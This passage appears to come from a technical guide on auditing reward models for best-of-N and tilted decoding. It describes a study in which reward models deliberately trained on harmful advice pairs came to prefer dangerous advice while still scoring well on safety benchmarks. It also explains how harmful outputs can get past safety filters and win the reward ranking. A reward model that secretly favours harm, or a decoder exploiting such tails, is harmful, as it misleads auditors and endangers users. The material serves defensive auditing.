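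The researchers also set targets for length and hedging, independently of which response was harmful. For testing, they used 799 pairs from a different language model, about 100 in each of eight domains. The harmful responses averaged 174 tokens and the sound ones 179. The harmful responses contained somewhat more hedge words, 3.4 compared with 2.6.

As a control, the researchers trained the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was preferred. This separates the effect of harmful content from that of any narrow extra training. The table gives the Llama version's results, with margins converted so that a positive margin favours the sound response.

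| Extra training | Harm preference rate, advice | Average margin, advice | Harm preference rate, open-ended questions | RewardBench 2 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | +37.1 | 0.5% | 96.3% |
| Politeness (control) | 9.5% | +3.0 | 0.1% | not reported |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | −2.6 | 16.9% | 85.3% |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | −3.6 | 36.9% | 89.8% |

The original model never preferred the harmful advice. After training on medical pairs alone, it preferred harmful advice in 86% of the pairs from the other seven domains, with rates from 55% on relationships to 100% on home safety. The version trained on financial pairs did so in 97% of pairs from the domains it had not seen. The paper gives this model's overall rate as 95.5% elsewhere, but the rates for the eight domains average 97.6%. The Qwen version had similar overall rates of 91.5% and 95.7%.

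Both harmful versions would score respectably on a leaderboard. A safety score of 89.8% is close to what Malik and colleagues reported for several well-regarded models used as judges, including Claude Opus 4 at 89.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88.1%. Overall scores fell only from 83.8% to 79.0% and 78.5%, still above the unmodified Qwen version's 77.9%. Ranking the two faults by safety score would also put them in the wrong order, since the financial model preferred harmful advice more often but lost fewer points.

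One reason is that the benchmark tests a different kind of harm. Its items pair a refusal with a compliant response to a request the model should decline. In the advice pairs, the question is innocent and both responses answer it, but one answer is dangerous. A reward model can learn to prefer dangerous advice while still scoring refusals above compliance on bad requests.

The weaker results on open-ended questions also suggest that the models had learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. The 800 pairs in this test were built on eight questions that other researchers had used to detect broad misbehaviour in language models. The financial version chose the harmful response 90% of the time on a question about a husband and 68% on one about making money quickly, but only 3% on one about historical figures. The overall rates were higher for Qwen, at 23.7% for the medical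 version and 51.0% for the financial one.

### How the preference reversed

A reward model turns text into internal lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates the reward from the one at the last token. The more closely that activation points in a certain direction, the higher the reward. In the original Llama version, the activations for sound and harmful advice were about 28° apart. All the extra training, including the control, reduced this angle to about 4°.

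After 10 of 63 training steps, the squeeze had removed 70% of the original gap between sound and harmful advice, measured relative to the reward direction, but the models still preferred sound advice in more than 90% of pairs. After that, only training on the harmful data rotated the activations slightly, leaving harmful advice between 1.0° and 1.4° closer to the reward direction than sound advice. Once the two are nearly together, a very small movement reverses the preference. The researchers did not show that the squeeze is necessary for the reversal. Showing this would require training that prevents the squeeze.

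Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't reflect how much the spread of rewards has narrowed. On RewardBench 2, the spread of the Llama version's rewards shrank three- to sixfold while most of the rankings stayed the same. An auditor who has both the original reward model and a modified copy can compare their spreads in a few minutes. A large drop shows that someone has retrained the model, but it doesn't show that the training was harmful, because the politeness control shrank the spread too.

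For a decoder that uses tilting, the smaller rewards act like a larger β and weaken any preference for sound advice. At β = 1, the financial model's reversed margin, which averages −3.6, still multiplies the odds of the harmful response over the sound one by about 35. Best-of-N would follow the reversed ranking completely.

Training for politeness, the control condition, raised the harm preference rate from 0% to 9.5%, or to 19.4% when the researchers updated all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. The politer responses were also vaguer and more hedged, and the harmful test responses contained more hedging, which may explain part of the increase. Developers often adjust a reward model's preferences about tone, and they should rerun the safety pairs afterwards, even if the new data contains nothing harmful.

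The study covers two reward models from one developer, and most of its settings used a single training run. The researchers altered the models on purpose and did not test whether using them in decoding or training would pass the harm on to a language model. The results show that a reward model can score well on safety and still prefer harmful advice almost every time, but how often this happens by accident is unknown.

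### What low and high scores justify

A low score on prompts that call for refusal is strong evidence of a fault in the reward model, but the auditor should first rule out two other explanations. The wrong chat format can lower scores on every subset, so normal scores on the other subsets make a format error unlikely. The benchmark's policy may also be stricter than the product's, and reading 20 or 30 failed items will usually show whether it is. If neither explains the failures, the auditor can say that the reward model scores harmful compliance above refusal on a given share of these prompts.

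A low score on harmful prompts is reason enough to choose another reward model or to investigate before going further, although, like a result on contrastive pairs, it doesn't give the decoder's harm rate. A low score on harmless prompts indicates that the reward model would favour needless refusals.

A high score justifies only the much weaker claim that the reward model usually ranks a refusal above compliance on these kinds of request, when the responses come from these language models. This may carry over poorly to other safety pairs. INF-ORM-70B's harm preference rate is at most 3.6% on RewardBench 2, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured 11.7% on their safety pairs and 18.6% on those about discrimination. They could also infer little about gender stereotypes from RewardBench rank. The score doesn't measure how the reward model treats dangerous answers to innocent questions, and because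 it counts errors without regard to their size, it can miss the few extreme rewards that a decoder would exploit.

An audit entry might read: "The reward model ranked the refusal first on 434 of 450 RewardBench 2 safety prompts. In a separate test, it preferred an unnecessary refusal on 12% of harmless prompts. We have not yet tested it on our base model's outputs."

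## Sampling the base model and grouping its high-reward harmful outputs

Contrastive pairs and benchmarks mostly test a reward model on text from other sources. A decoder chooses among the base model's own outputs, so the auditor next draws a large number of those and looks for harmful ones near the top of the reward ranking. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Draw many outputs for each prompt from the base model, with the prompt format and sampling settings that the decoder will use.
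2. Score every output with the reward model.
3. Rank the outputs within each prompt.
4. Send the top scorers and a random control group from the rest to the harm judge.
5. Embed the harmful high scorers as lists of numbers and cluster them.
6. Read examples from each cluster and name what they share.
7. Edit the shared feature out and score the texts again, to test whether it causes the high reward.

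No published study appears to run all seven steps. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* comes closest. It draws, scores and labels outputs on a large scale, but analyses the harmful ones as a single class. The clustering step comes from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which groups a language model's outputs without using any reward. The editing test comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) and *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Ranking within prompts follows from how developers train reward models. Clustering only the harmful, highly rewarded outputs is an inference from how decoders work, and its success rate is unknown.

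### Drawing outputs under the decoder's settings

Sampling settings can remove a whole cluster from the sample. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 95%, and discards the rest. Suppose the base model gives 97% probability to a first token that begins a refusal. Top-p sampling at 95% then discards every other first token, so an auditor using it would never find a compliant answer that starts differently, though a decoder that sampled without top-p could still return one.

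The sampling temperature, which is separate from β, has a similar effect, because a low temperature makes improbable tokens rarer. An auditor can raise it to find more varied outputs, but should keep those separate from the main sample, since their frequencies no longer match the decoder's. The system prompt and length limit should also match the product's. If the audit stops at 512 tokens and the product allows 2,000, the auditor will miss any harm that appears after the first 512.

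*Safety Hacking* sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 893 prompts, a total of 228,608. The prompts came from three public collections of harmful requests, so the results do not describe ordinary use. The decoder under study discarded outputs rejected by a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, and returned the highest-reward output that remained. A HarmBench classifier served as the harm judge.

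With the reward model Beaver-7B, the share of returned outputs that were harmful rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. When the researchers switched to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and kept the same outputs, filter decisions and labels, the share fell to 6.8% at N = 256. Under both reward models, only harmful outputs passed the filter in 1.6% of cases at N = 256. In the remaining cases where a harmful output was returned, it had outscored the best safe one. These made up 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, so the difference between the two reward models comes entirely from how they ranked the outputs.

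An auditor choosing between reward models can do the same. Drawing outputs usually takes the most resources, and one sample can be reused for every candidate, although each new reward model has its own top-scoring outputs, which may need labels.

### Why the ranking stays within each prompt

Rewards for different prompts are not comparable, so a single ranking of all the outputs would be misleading. Suppose outputs for a story prompt score between 8 and 12, while outputs for a medical question score between −4 and 2. The ranking would place every story above a dangerous medical answer with a reward of 2, even though best-of-N would return that answer whenever it was among the N samples.

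To compare outputs across prompts, the auditor can subtract the median reward of the safe outputs for the same prompt from each output's reward. A percentile rank also works, but it discards the size of the difference, which determines how strongly tilting favours the output.

### Labelling the middle as well as the top

If 6% of the top-scoring outputs are harmful, the reward model may be favouring harm, or the base model may produce that much harm at every reward level. The auditor can distinguish these cases by comparing that rate with the harm rate in the random control group. The control group also provides the ordinary outputs needed to estimate the averages in the odds formula.

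In the worked example from the opening section, 1,500 draws would contain about 3 outputs from the harmful cluster, 27 ordinary harmful ones and 1,470 safe ones. If the auditor has the judge label the 50 highest-reward outputs and a control group of 200 drawn at random from the rest, the judge should find 3 harmful outputs in the top group (6%) and about 4 in the control group (2%). But if reward and harm were unrelated, a gap at least this large would still arise about one time in seven. One prompt is rarely enough to show that they are related, so the auditor should check whether the same gap appears across many prompts.

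Auditors should also read the safe outputs at the top of the ranking. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to provoke harmful responses from several versions of a chatbot. One version generated 16 responses and showed the worker the two that a reward model scored as least harmful. It was the hardest version to provoke at every model size, so selecting by reward can make a system considerably safer. The researchers had trained that reward model on comparisons of harmfulness as well as helpfulness. They noticed, however, that this version tended to stay harmless by being evasive. An auditor who finds no harm at the top of the ranking should check whether the outputs there are vague non-answers.

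### Grouping the harmful high scorers

Reading outputs at random is a slow way to find rare behaviour, because most outputs resemble one another. Casper and colleagues used diversity subsampling instead. They grouped the outputs by the language model's internal activations at each output's last token, using K-means, which places K centres so that the outputs lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. They then drew evenly from every group, however small. For a model whose activations were not available, they used a separate text encoder.

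If a harmful cluster made up 0.2% of the outputs and formed its own group among 50, taking 10 outputs from each group would give 500 texts, 10 of them from that cluster. A random 500 would contain one on average. Taking equal numbers from each group distorts the frequencies, so the auditor must weight the results by group size.

However, k-means may not give such a small cluster its own group. In 30,000 draws from the worked example, 29,400 outputs are safe and 60 belong to the harmful cluster. The algorithm reduces the total distance more by splitting the safe outputs into more groups than by isolating those 60 texts, unless they are very unusual. So it makes sense to select by harm and reward before clustering. If the auditor keeps only the harmful outputs that score above most safe ones, just those 60 remain, and differences among them are much easier to see.

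The number of clusters, K, affects what the auditor notices. If K is too small, instructions for fraud and bad medical advice may end up in one group that seems to share only a confident tone. Too large a K splits one fault into several groups that each look too rare to matter. The auditor can try several values of K and trust the groups that persist. The estimate of the decoder's harm rate should include every group, however small.

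The groups also depend on the choice of embedding. A general text encoder mainly separates topics, so with many prompts it may just group the outputs by prompt. Subtracting the average embedding of each prompt's outputs reduces this effect. The reward model's own activations are more likely to reveal shared features that it scores highly, such as a particular layout, but they may not distinguish kinds of harm that the reward model does not detect. One dangerous sentence barely changes the embedding of a long answer, but if the judge marks the harmful passage, the auditor can embed that passage separately.

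Casper and colleagues tried only K-means, so their study does not show which clustering method works best. Ganguli and colleagues mapped nearly 39,000 attacks by their crowdworkers using UMAP, an algorithm that places similar texts close together on a flat map. They coloured each point by how successful the attack was and labelled the clusters by hand. An auditor could colour the points by reward instead.

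### Naming what a cluster shares

The auditor should read each cluster's highest-scoring members and some from its middle, alongside safe outputs for the same prompts. A feature that the safe outputs share doesn't help explain the cluster, so "gives numbered steps" is a useful name only if most of the safe outputs don't have numbered steps.

Reading the outputs may also show that the labels lack a needed category. Casper and colleagues planned to sort a language model's statements into true and false, but many were opinions or were too vague or obscure to judge. They added a third label, "neither", which 18% of the 20,000 statements received. When they instead used a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, their search for falsehoods returned violent or toxic text that made no claim. An auditor who adds a category of harm at this stage should have someone who can't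 see the rewards judge the whole labelled sample again, including the control group.

A language model can suggest names for the features a reward model favours, but its suggestions need testing. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used one to propose such features and refine them over repeated rounds. In a study by He et al., GPT-4o explained why one response scored higher than another, and the researchers then edited both responses to test the explanation. If it was right, adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower it. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, compared with the 25% that would have passed if each edit had moved the reward up or down at random. Smaller models that He et al. trained on the results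 of such tests did better, but only 38% to 48% of their explanations passed.

### Testing the feature by editing it out

A single edit can mislead even when the editor follows instructions. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by adding typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asking GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant. In one case, GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing those two scores would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter had no effect.

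Their method therefore compares the two rewrites, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with contrastive pairs. For a cluster whose members all have the suspected feature, the estimate is

effect of the feature = average of [r(feature removed, then restored) − r(feature removed)]

This works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of incidental changes in both directions and those changes add the same amount to the reward with or without the feature. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

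Edits are likely to fail the requirement about incidental changes when the feature is the harm itself. A language model will readily remove dangerous advice, but when asked to put it back, it may refuse, soften it or add a warning. The auditor can avoid this by restoring the original passage word for word. Stylistic features such as layout or tone are easier to both remove and restore.

Some of the change in reward may also come from rewording alone, the weakness that Zang and colleagues measured. As a control, the auditor can paraphrase cluster members without removing the feature and measure how much their rewards change. When an edit deletes a harmful passage, the auditor should run a second control that deletes a harmless passage of similar length.

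After these checks, the result points to one of the causes described in the opening section.

| Edit | Change in reward | Likely cause of the high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the harmful content, keep the style | Falls sharply | The reward model favours compliance or the harmful detail |
| Remove the harmful content, keep the style | Hardly changes | The reward model does not detect the harm and rewards something else |
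| Remove the style feature, keep the harm | Falls to the level of safe outputs | The style feature accounts for the lead |

The auditor should compare the effect of removing a feature with the cluster's lead over the safe outputs. If a cluster leads by 3 points and removing its numbered steps lowers its score by 0.5, the reward model does favour numbered steps, but something else accounts for most of the lead.

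### How many draws are enough

If a cluster has probability p under the base model, the chance that at least one of n draws comes from it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the cluster in the worked example, with p = 0.2%, 256 draws give a 40% chance, so a sample as large as the one in *Safety Hacking* would probably miss it on any single prompt. A 95% chance takes about 1,500 draws. One output is not enough to identify a cluster, though, and an auditor who wants a 95% chance of getting at least five members to compare needs about 4,600 draws.

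Showing that a decoder is unlikely to return such outputs takes many more draws. Let q be the probability that one draw is a harmful output that would beat every safe candidate. Best-of-N returns one of these with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is close to N·q when N·q is small. Keeping this probability below 1% therefore requires q to be below about 0.01/N. If n draws contain no such output, the 95% upper confidence limit on q is about 3/n, which reaches 0.01/N when n is about 300N.

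| Aim, for one prompt | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| See a 0.2% cluster at least once, with 95% probability | 1,500 |
| See at least five of its members, with 95% probability | 4,600 |
| Show that best-of-16 selects these outputs less than 1% of the time | 4,800 |
| The same for best-of-100 | 30,000 |
| The same for best-of-256 | 76,800 |

The cluster in the worked example is common enough to break the 1% limit at any N above 5.

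For best-of-100, the reward model has to score all 30,000 outputs, but the harm judge needs to label only those above a threshold. In practice, nobody knows the highest reward that a safe output could get, and a harmful output can also win because the safe outputs in that set of 100 score poorly. The bounds in *Safety Hacking* suggest a way to handle both problems. The auditor uses a separate sample to pick a threshold such that 5% of outputs are safe and score above it. The chance that a set of 100 contains no such output is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If none of the 30,000 outputs is both harmful and above the threshold, the chance that a set of 100 contains one is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Best-of-100 therefore returns a harmful output less than about 1.6% of the time on that prompt. The judge has to label about 1,500 outputs, and the result holds only if it misses no harmful ones.

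A small sample can also include members of a harmful group but miss the group's highest-reward outputs. In a simulation in *Safety Hacking*, 1% of outputs were harmful but passed the safety filter. Their rewards averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0, while the safe outputs' rewards averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so ranking groups by average reward would have placed the harmful one last. A sample of 256 would typically include two or three of the harmful outputs, most of them scoring below the average safe one. Yet harmful outputs outnumber safe ones by more than ten to one among rewards above 1.5, and 78% of samples of that size would contain no harmful output with a reward that high. The harmful share of returned outputs rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to more than 99.9% at N = 8,192.

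The 300N rule assumes that the decoder draws complete outputs independently, so it does not cover sequential Monte Carlo or other decoders that use rewards to steer unfinished text.

### Pooling across prompts

Auditors can rarely draw thirty thousand samples for every prompt, so they will want to combine prompts. Combining works well for finding faults that related prompts share. If the same kind of 0.2% cluster exists for ten similar prompts, drawing 256 samples from each will find it at least once with 99% probability. The auditor can then cluster the harmful high-scoring outputs from all ten prompts together, using each output's lead within its own prompt instead of its raw reward.

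Pooling draws across prompts can also bound the average rate at which best-of-n would select a harmful output. Suppose 30,000 draws, 60 for each of 500 prompts, include no harmful output that would beat every safe candidate for its prompt. We can then say with 95% confidence that best-of-100 would select such an output less than 1% of the time on average over those prompts.

The average can hide a prompt on which the decoder nearly always fails. If one of the 500 prompts has a harmful cluster with a probability of 2% and the rest have none, 60 draws will miss the cluster 30% of the time. Best-of-100 would return an output from it 87% of the time. *Safety Hacking* proves that if harmful outputs dominate the highest rewards on some share of prompts, the overall harm rate eventually reaches at least that share as N grows, however safe the other prompts are.

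The 500 prompts may also miss rare but dangerous types of request. If one user request in 500 is of a dangerous type, a random set of 500 prompts will contain none of that type 37% of the time, and drawing more outputs for the prompts already in the set won't help. For estimating harm over all requests, it is usually better to use more prompts and draw fewer outputs for each.

A reasonable compromise is to draw a few hundred outputs for every prompt, then tens of thousands for a small number of prompts, including those where harmful outputs scored highest and those where a harmful answer would do the most damage. The second round needs fresh draws because the auditor chose some of its prompts based on their first-round results, and counting those results again would overstate the harm.

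## Predicting how often the decoder will return harm

An auditor can use a set of scored and labelled outputs to predict the harm rate of best-of-N or tilting without running either. The same set works for every N and β, so the auditor can compare settings before anyone chooses one.

### Forecasting best-of-N

Suppose the auditor has M outputs for a prompt. One way to forecast best-of-N is to pick N of them at random, note whether the highest-scoring one is harmful, and repeat many times. A formula gives the average over every possible pick. Rank the outputs from the lowest reward (k = 1) to the highest (k = M), breaking ties at random. Output k wins only if the other N − 1 outputs all come from the k − 1 below it, so

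P(output k wins) = C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The forecast harm rate is the sum of these probabilities over the harmful outputs.

With M = 5 and N = 2, there are ten possible pairs:

| Rank from the bottom | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs it wins | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Probability of winning | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

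Suppose five of the base model's outputs are ranked from lowest reward (1) to highest (5), and two of them are harmful, so the base model's harm rate is 40%. If the harmful outputs are ranked 2 and 5, the forecast for best-of-2 is 50%. If they are ranked 1 and 2, the forecast is 10%.

In the worked example from the opening section, 1,500 draws contain about three outputs from the high-reward harmful cluster. The formula predicts a harm rate of 18.7% for best-of-100, close to the true 18.1%. The winner is one of the 45 highest-scoring outputs about 96% of the time, so people can check most of the labels that matter by reading those 45.

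The forecast is right on average, but one based on a single sample can be well off. About nine times in ten, a sample of 1,500 draws contains between one and six members of the cluster, which gives a forecast between 7% and 34%. The forecast gets cruder as N approaches M. When they are equal, the top-scoring output is always selected, so the forecast for that prompt is either 0% or 100%. Averaging over several hundred prompts can still give a useful figure, and bootstrapping the prompts gives a confidence interval for it.

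If the decoder also uses a safety filter, the auditor ranks every rejected output below every accepted one. If a rejected output ranks first among the N candidates, the filter has rejected all of them and the decoder returns nothing. Soft best-of-N has no equally simple formula, but the auditor can draw random sets of N outputs, calculate how likely the decoder is to pick a harmful output from each set, and average the results.

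### Forecasting tilting

For tilting, the auditor weights each sample by exp(r/β) and divides the total weight of the harmful samples by the total weight of all samples. This is the odds formula with sample averages in place of the true averages.

A few high-reward samples can hold most of the weight, so the effective sample size is a better guide to the forecast's precision than the number of draws. With an effective sample size of 15, the forecast is roughly as precise as one from 15 outputs drawn directly from the tilted distribution. The next table shows how the forecast for the worked example at β = 0.5, where the true harm rate is 45%, varies with the number of cluster members among 1,500 draws.

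| Cluster members drawn | Forecast harm rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1,480 |
| 1 | 22% | 22 |
| 3 | 45% | 15 |
| 6 | 62% | 15 |

The typical sample, with three members of the cluster, has an effective sample size of about 15, compared with about 880 at β = 1. When the effective sample size is low, the auditor should draw more outputs or plan for a larger β. A high effective sample size does not by itself show that the forecast is reliable, because the roughly 5% of samples that miss the cluster have the highest effective sizes and the worst forecasts. The auditor should therefore also report the number of draws and the rarest cluster that so many draws would probably reveal.

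Monteiro Paes and colleagues used forecasts of this kind to predict the gain in average reward. The forecasts usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but needed more samples when β was small. Forecasting rare harm can take many more, so this figure is better read as a minimum.

The forecast describes exact tilting, which practical decoders only approximate. If a decoder steers unfinished text, as sequential Monte Carlo does, the auditor also has to run it and label its outputs. Best-of-N doesn't require this extra step, and a developer may lose little by using it. On one safety task and one summarisation task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N gained almost as much reward as any method could for the same KL divergence from the base model.

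### How harm gets past a filter and wins

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* analyses best-of-N with a filter. The harm rate depends on two quantities, the joint tail masses, which combine how common each kind of output is with how highly it scores. For a reward threshold t:

- S(t) is the probability that one output of the base model is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t.
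- H(t) is the probability that it is harmful, passes the filter and has a reward above t.

For any threshold t,

harm rate ≥ (1 − S(t))^N − (1 − S(t) − H(t))^N

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one accepted harmful output scores above t and no accepted safe one does. In that case a harmful output must win. The upper bound reverses the argument. If an accepted safe output scores above some threshold u and no accepted harmful one does, a safe output must win, so

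harm rate ≤ 1 − (1 − H(u))^N + (1 − S(u) − H(u))^N

The auditor can try many thresholds and keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. Suppose the filter in the worked example accepts everything. A threshold of 1 separates the cluster from all the safe outputs, and a threshold of −0.5 separates the safe outputs from the ordinary harmful ones. For best-of-100, both bounds equal 18.1%. With a real reward model, the rewards of safe and harmful outputs overlap, so the bounds are further apart.

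A quicker check is to multiply each tail mass by N, which gives the average number of each kind of output in a set of N. If a set contains on average three accepted harmful outputs above the threshold and 0.1 accepted safe ones, the harm rate is at least 85%.

Harm becomes nearly certain as N grows if the threshold can rise with N so that the expected number of safe outputs above it goes to zero while the expected number of harmful ones grows without limit. This can happen even if the filter and the reward model are almost perfectly accurate on average. The proof uses a base model with two possible outputs. The harmful one has probability ε, just passes the filter and gets a slightly higher reward than the safe one. The root-mean-square errors of the filter and the reward model both shrink in proportion to √ε. But best-of-N returns the harmful output whenever that output is among the N samples,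 which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000. The average error in the reward is then 1% of the error on the harmful output, but the decoder returns harm 95% of the time with about 30,000 draws and 1% of the time with 100. The theorem therefore shows that we can't use average accuracy to determine which N is safe, but it doesn't establish that an accurate filter fails at any particular N.

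Controls in the paper's simulation show that a large N does not cause harm by itself. The harmful outputs that came to dominate had rewards with a standard deviation of 1.0. When the researchers reduced this standard deviation to 0.2, the same as for the safe outputs, the harm rate fell to zero by N = 32. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the harm rate reached 70% at N = 8,192.

### The experiment with two reward models

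The researchers' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows the same competition among real responses. They used 179 of their 893 prompts to choose settings and tested on the other 714, with 256 responses to each. A response passed the filter if Llama Guard 3 gave it at least a 95% probability of being safe. For N below 256, the results are averages over 100 random orderings of the responses, which approximates the ranking formula. The harm rates exclude cases in which the filter rejected every candidate.

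The table splits the harm rate at N = 256 between the two ways a harmful response can win. Because of rounding, the parts do not always add up exactly to the total.

| Filter and reward model | Harm at N = 1 | Harm at N = 256 | No safe candidate | Harmful candidate outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver-7B | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
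| ShieldGemma-2B, Beaver-7B | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

At N = 1 there is only one candidate to rank, so all the harm comes from the filter's mistakes. As N grows, sets without a safe candidate become rare, and whether the decoder returns harm depends almost entirely on the ranking. Beaver often ranked a harmful response first. Under Skywork, the scores of safe responses reached further into the upper tail, so the harm rate fell. Picking an accepted candidate at random kept the harm rate near its N = 1 level, which confirms that drawing more responses was not enough to raise it.

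The third row shows the same pattern with another filter, but the increase is only about twice the standard error of the N = 256 figure, and the researchers treat it as supporting evidence. Leaving out the cases with no answer also understates the increase. The share of requests for which ShieldGemma rejected every candidate fell from 14% to 1%, so harm rose from roughly 10% to 15% of all requests.

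Ordinary use would produce much lower rates of harm than these adversarial prompts. If one request in a hundred resembled them and the others never led to harm, the overall rate with Beaver would rise from about 0.09% to 0.13%. The base model had been tuned to follow instructions, which usually includes some training to refuse. A model without that tuning could give very different results. The absolute rates also depend on the harm judge, a HarmBench classifier whose labels the researchers do not treat as ground truth.

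### What Beaver was trained to value

Beaver's training probably explains its ranking. Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, a method for training chatbots that uses two models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes them as a reward model trained on helpfulness labels and a separate cost model trained on harmfulness labels. The experiment used the reward model without the cost model. A reward model trained for helpfulness can be expected to favour responses that comply with harmful requests, and the filter was this decoder's only safeguard against returning them.

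The comparison does not prove that this is the cause, because Beaver and Skywork differ in more than their labels. But it shows why an auditor should find out whether a reward model's developers meant it to work alone, since half of a two-part system may have a fault when used alone that the complete system would not have.

### Turning the forecast into a decision

The developer should set the highest acceptable harm rate before seeing the forecast, then compare it with the upper end of the forecast's interval. If the upper end exceeds that rate, knowing how often harmful candidates win in each of the two ways helps the developer choose a remedy. When the decoder often has no safe candidate, a better base model or more draws might help, but a new reward model will not. When harmful candidates outscore safe ones, the developer can change the reward model, the decoder's settings or the score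 itself.

The best direct evidence supports replacing the reward model. In the experiment, switching from Beaver to Skywork halved the harm rate at N = 256 and brought it below the rate for a single draw. The result covers only N up to 256, and a few harmful responses with extreme rewards could reverse the trend at larger N.

### Lowering N or raising β

A smaller N limits harm whatever the reward model prefers. As Sriraman and Block note, best-of-N multiplies an output's probability by at most N. If one in 100,000 of the base model's outputs is harmful, best-of-16 returns harm at most 0.016% of the time. The limit is less useful when the base rate is high. With Beaver, reducing N from 256 to 1 would lower the harm rate only from 13.4% to 9.1% and would lose all the benefit of choosing by reward.

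The smallest N does not always produce the least harm. In the worked example, the harm rate is lowest at N = 2. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as N grows, the average of any bounded measure of true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. As stated, the theorem is too general, because the average can change direction twice. Suppose that, from the lowest reward to the highest, 50% of outputs are harmful, the next 49% are safe, the next 0.99% are harmful and the top 0.01% are safe. The harm rate falls from 51% at N = 1 to 7% at N = 6, rises to 94% at N = 500, and is below 1% at N = 50,000. The auditor should therefore plot the forecast for every N up to the planned one instead of searching for a single turning point.

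Khalaf and colleagues also offer a tuning method, HedgeTune, which uses samples with both a reward and a trusted score of true quality to find the N or temperature at which further optimisation would stop improving the true score. In one test, they made the reward model rank the top 5% of 60,000 responses in the wrong order. Soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature then achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about N = 50 onwards. In a second test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, some of them on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning again found the peak in the true score. When a reward model was always at odds with the true score, the best choice was to use the base model unchanged.

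These tests measured general quality. An auditor could use a harm label as the true score, but the setting with the least harm may give worse answers, so the auditor would also need to measure quality separately.

Raising β weakens the reward in the same way. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from errors in the reward depends on exp(error/β). If a reward model overrates an output by 3 points, tilting multiplies that output's weight by about 20 at β = 1 and by about 400 at β = 0.5. In the worked example, raising β from 0.5 to 1 reduces the harm rate from 45% to 4.6% and makes the forecast far more reliable. But if the reward model mostly favours safe outputs, a larger β reduces that protection.

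### Bounding the departure from the base model

Another option is to limit how far the decoder can move from the base model, however many outputs it draws. Sriraman and Block propose returning a random output from the top 1/K of the candidates by reward, which multiplies any output's probability by at most about K. If the decoder in the worked example draws 1,000 outputs and returns one of the top 100 at random (K = 10), its harm rate is about 2%, compared with 86% for best-of-1,000. Best-of-10 also gives about 2% and needs far fewer draws, but the top-1/K rule's harm rate doesn't climb if someone later increases the number of draws. Sriraman and Block's theory concerns how often people would prefer the result, so it doesn't show how well the rule limits harm.

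*Safety Hacking* tests a different limit, constrained pessimistic sampling. This method clips very high and very low rewards and makes an accepted output's weight grow in a straight line with its reward, where tilting makes it grow exponentially. Let h be the share of harmful outputs among those the filter accepts, R the range of rewards after clipping and c the strength of the penalty for departing from the accepted outputs' original distribution. Then, for any N,

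harm rate ≤ h + √((R/c) · h · (1 − h))

The guarantee is loose. In the simulation, h was 2.5%, R was 4 and c was 1, so the bound allowed a harm rate of up to 34%, but the measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. With a much weaker penalty, c = 0.02, the measured rate reached 15% at N = 8,192.

The results with language models depended on the reward model. With Beaver, the regularised sampler stayed closer than best-of-N to the harm rate of a random accepted response. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned harm 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Ranking by Skywork's scores reduced harm, and the sampler weakened that effect. A bound of this kind makes sense when the auditor distrusts the upper tail of the scores, but the forecast should include ordinary best-of-N for comparison.

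### Adding a separate harm cost

The developer can also change the score. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment*, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

new score = r − λ · cost

Here a cost model trained on judgments of harm supplies the cost, and λ sets its weight. The developer chooses the highest acceptable average cost, samples responses from the base model for a small set of prompts, and calculates the average cost after tilting by the new score. Raising λ never increases this average, so a simple search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. A larger λ would reduce helpfulness unnecessarily.

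Suppose the cost in the worked example is 1 for every harmful output and 0 for every safe one. At β = 0.5, a λ of about 1.85 lowers the harm rate from 45% to 2%, and a λ of 3 lowers it to 0.2%. But if the cost model assigns the cluster a cost of 0, no value of λ will lower the harm rate.

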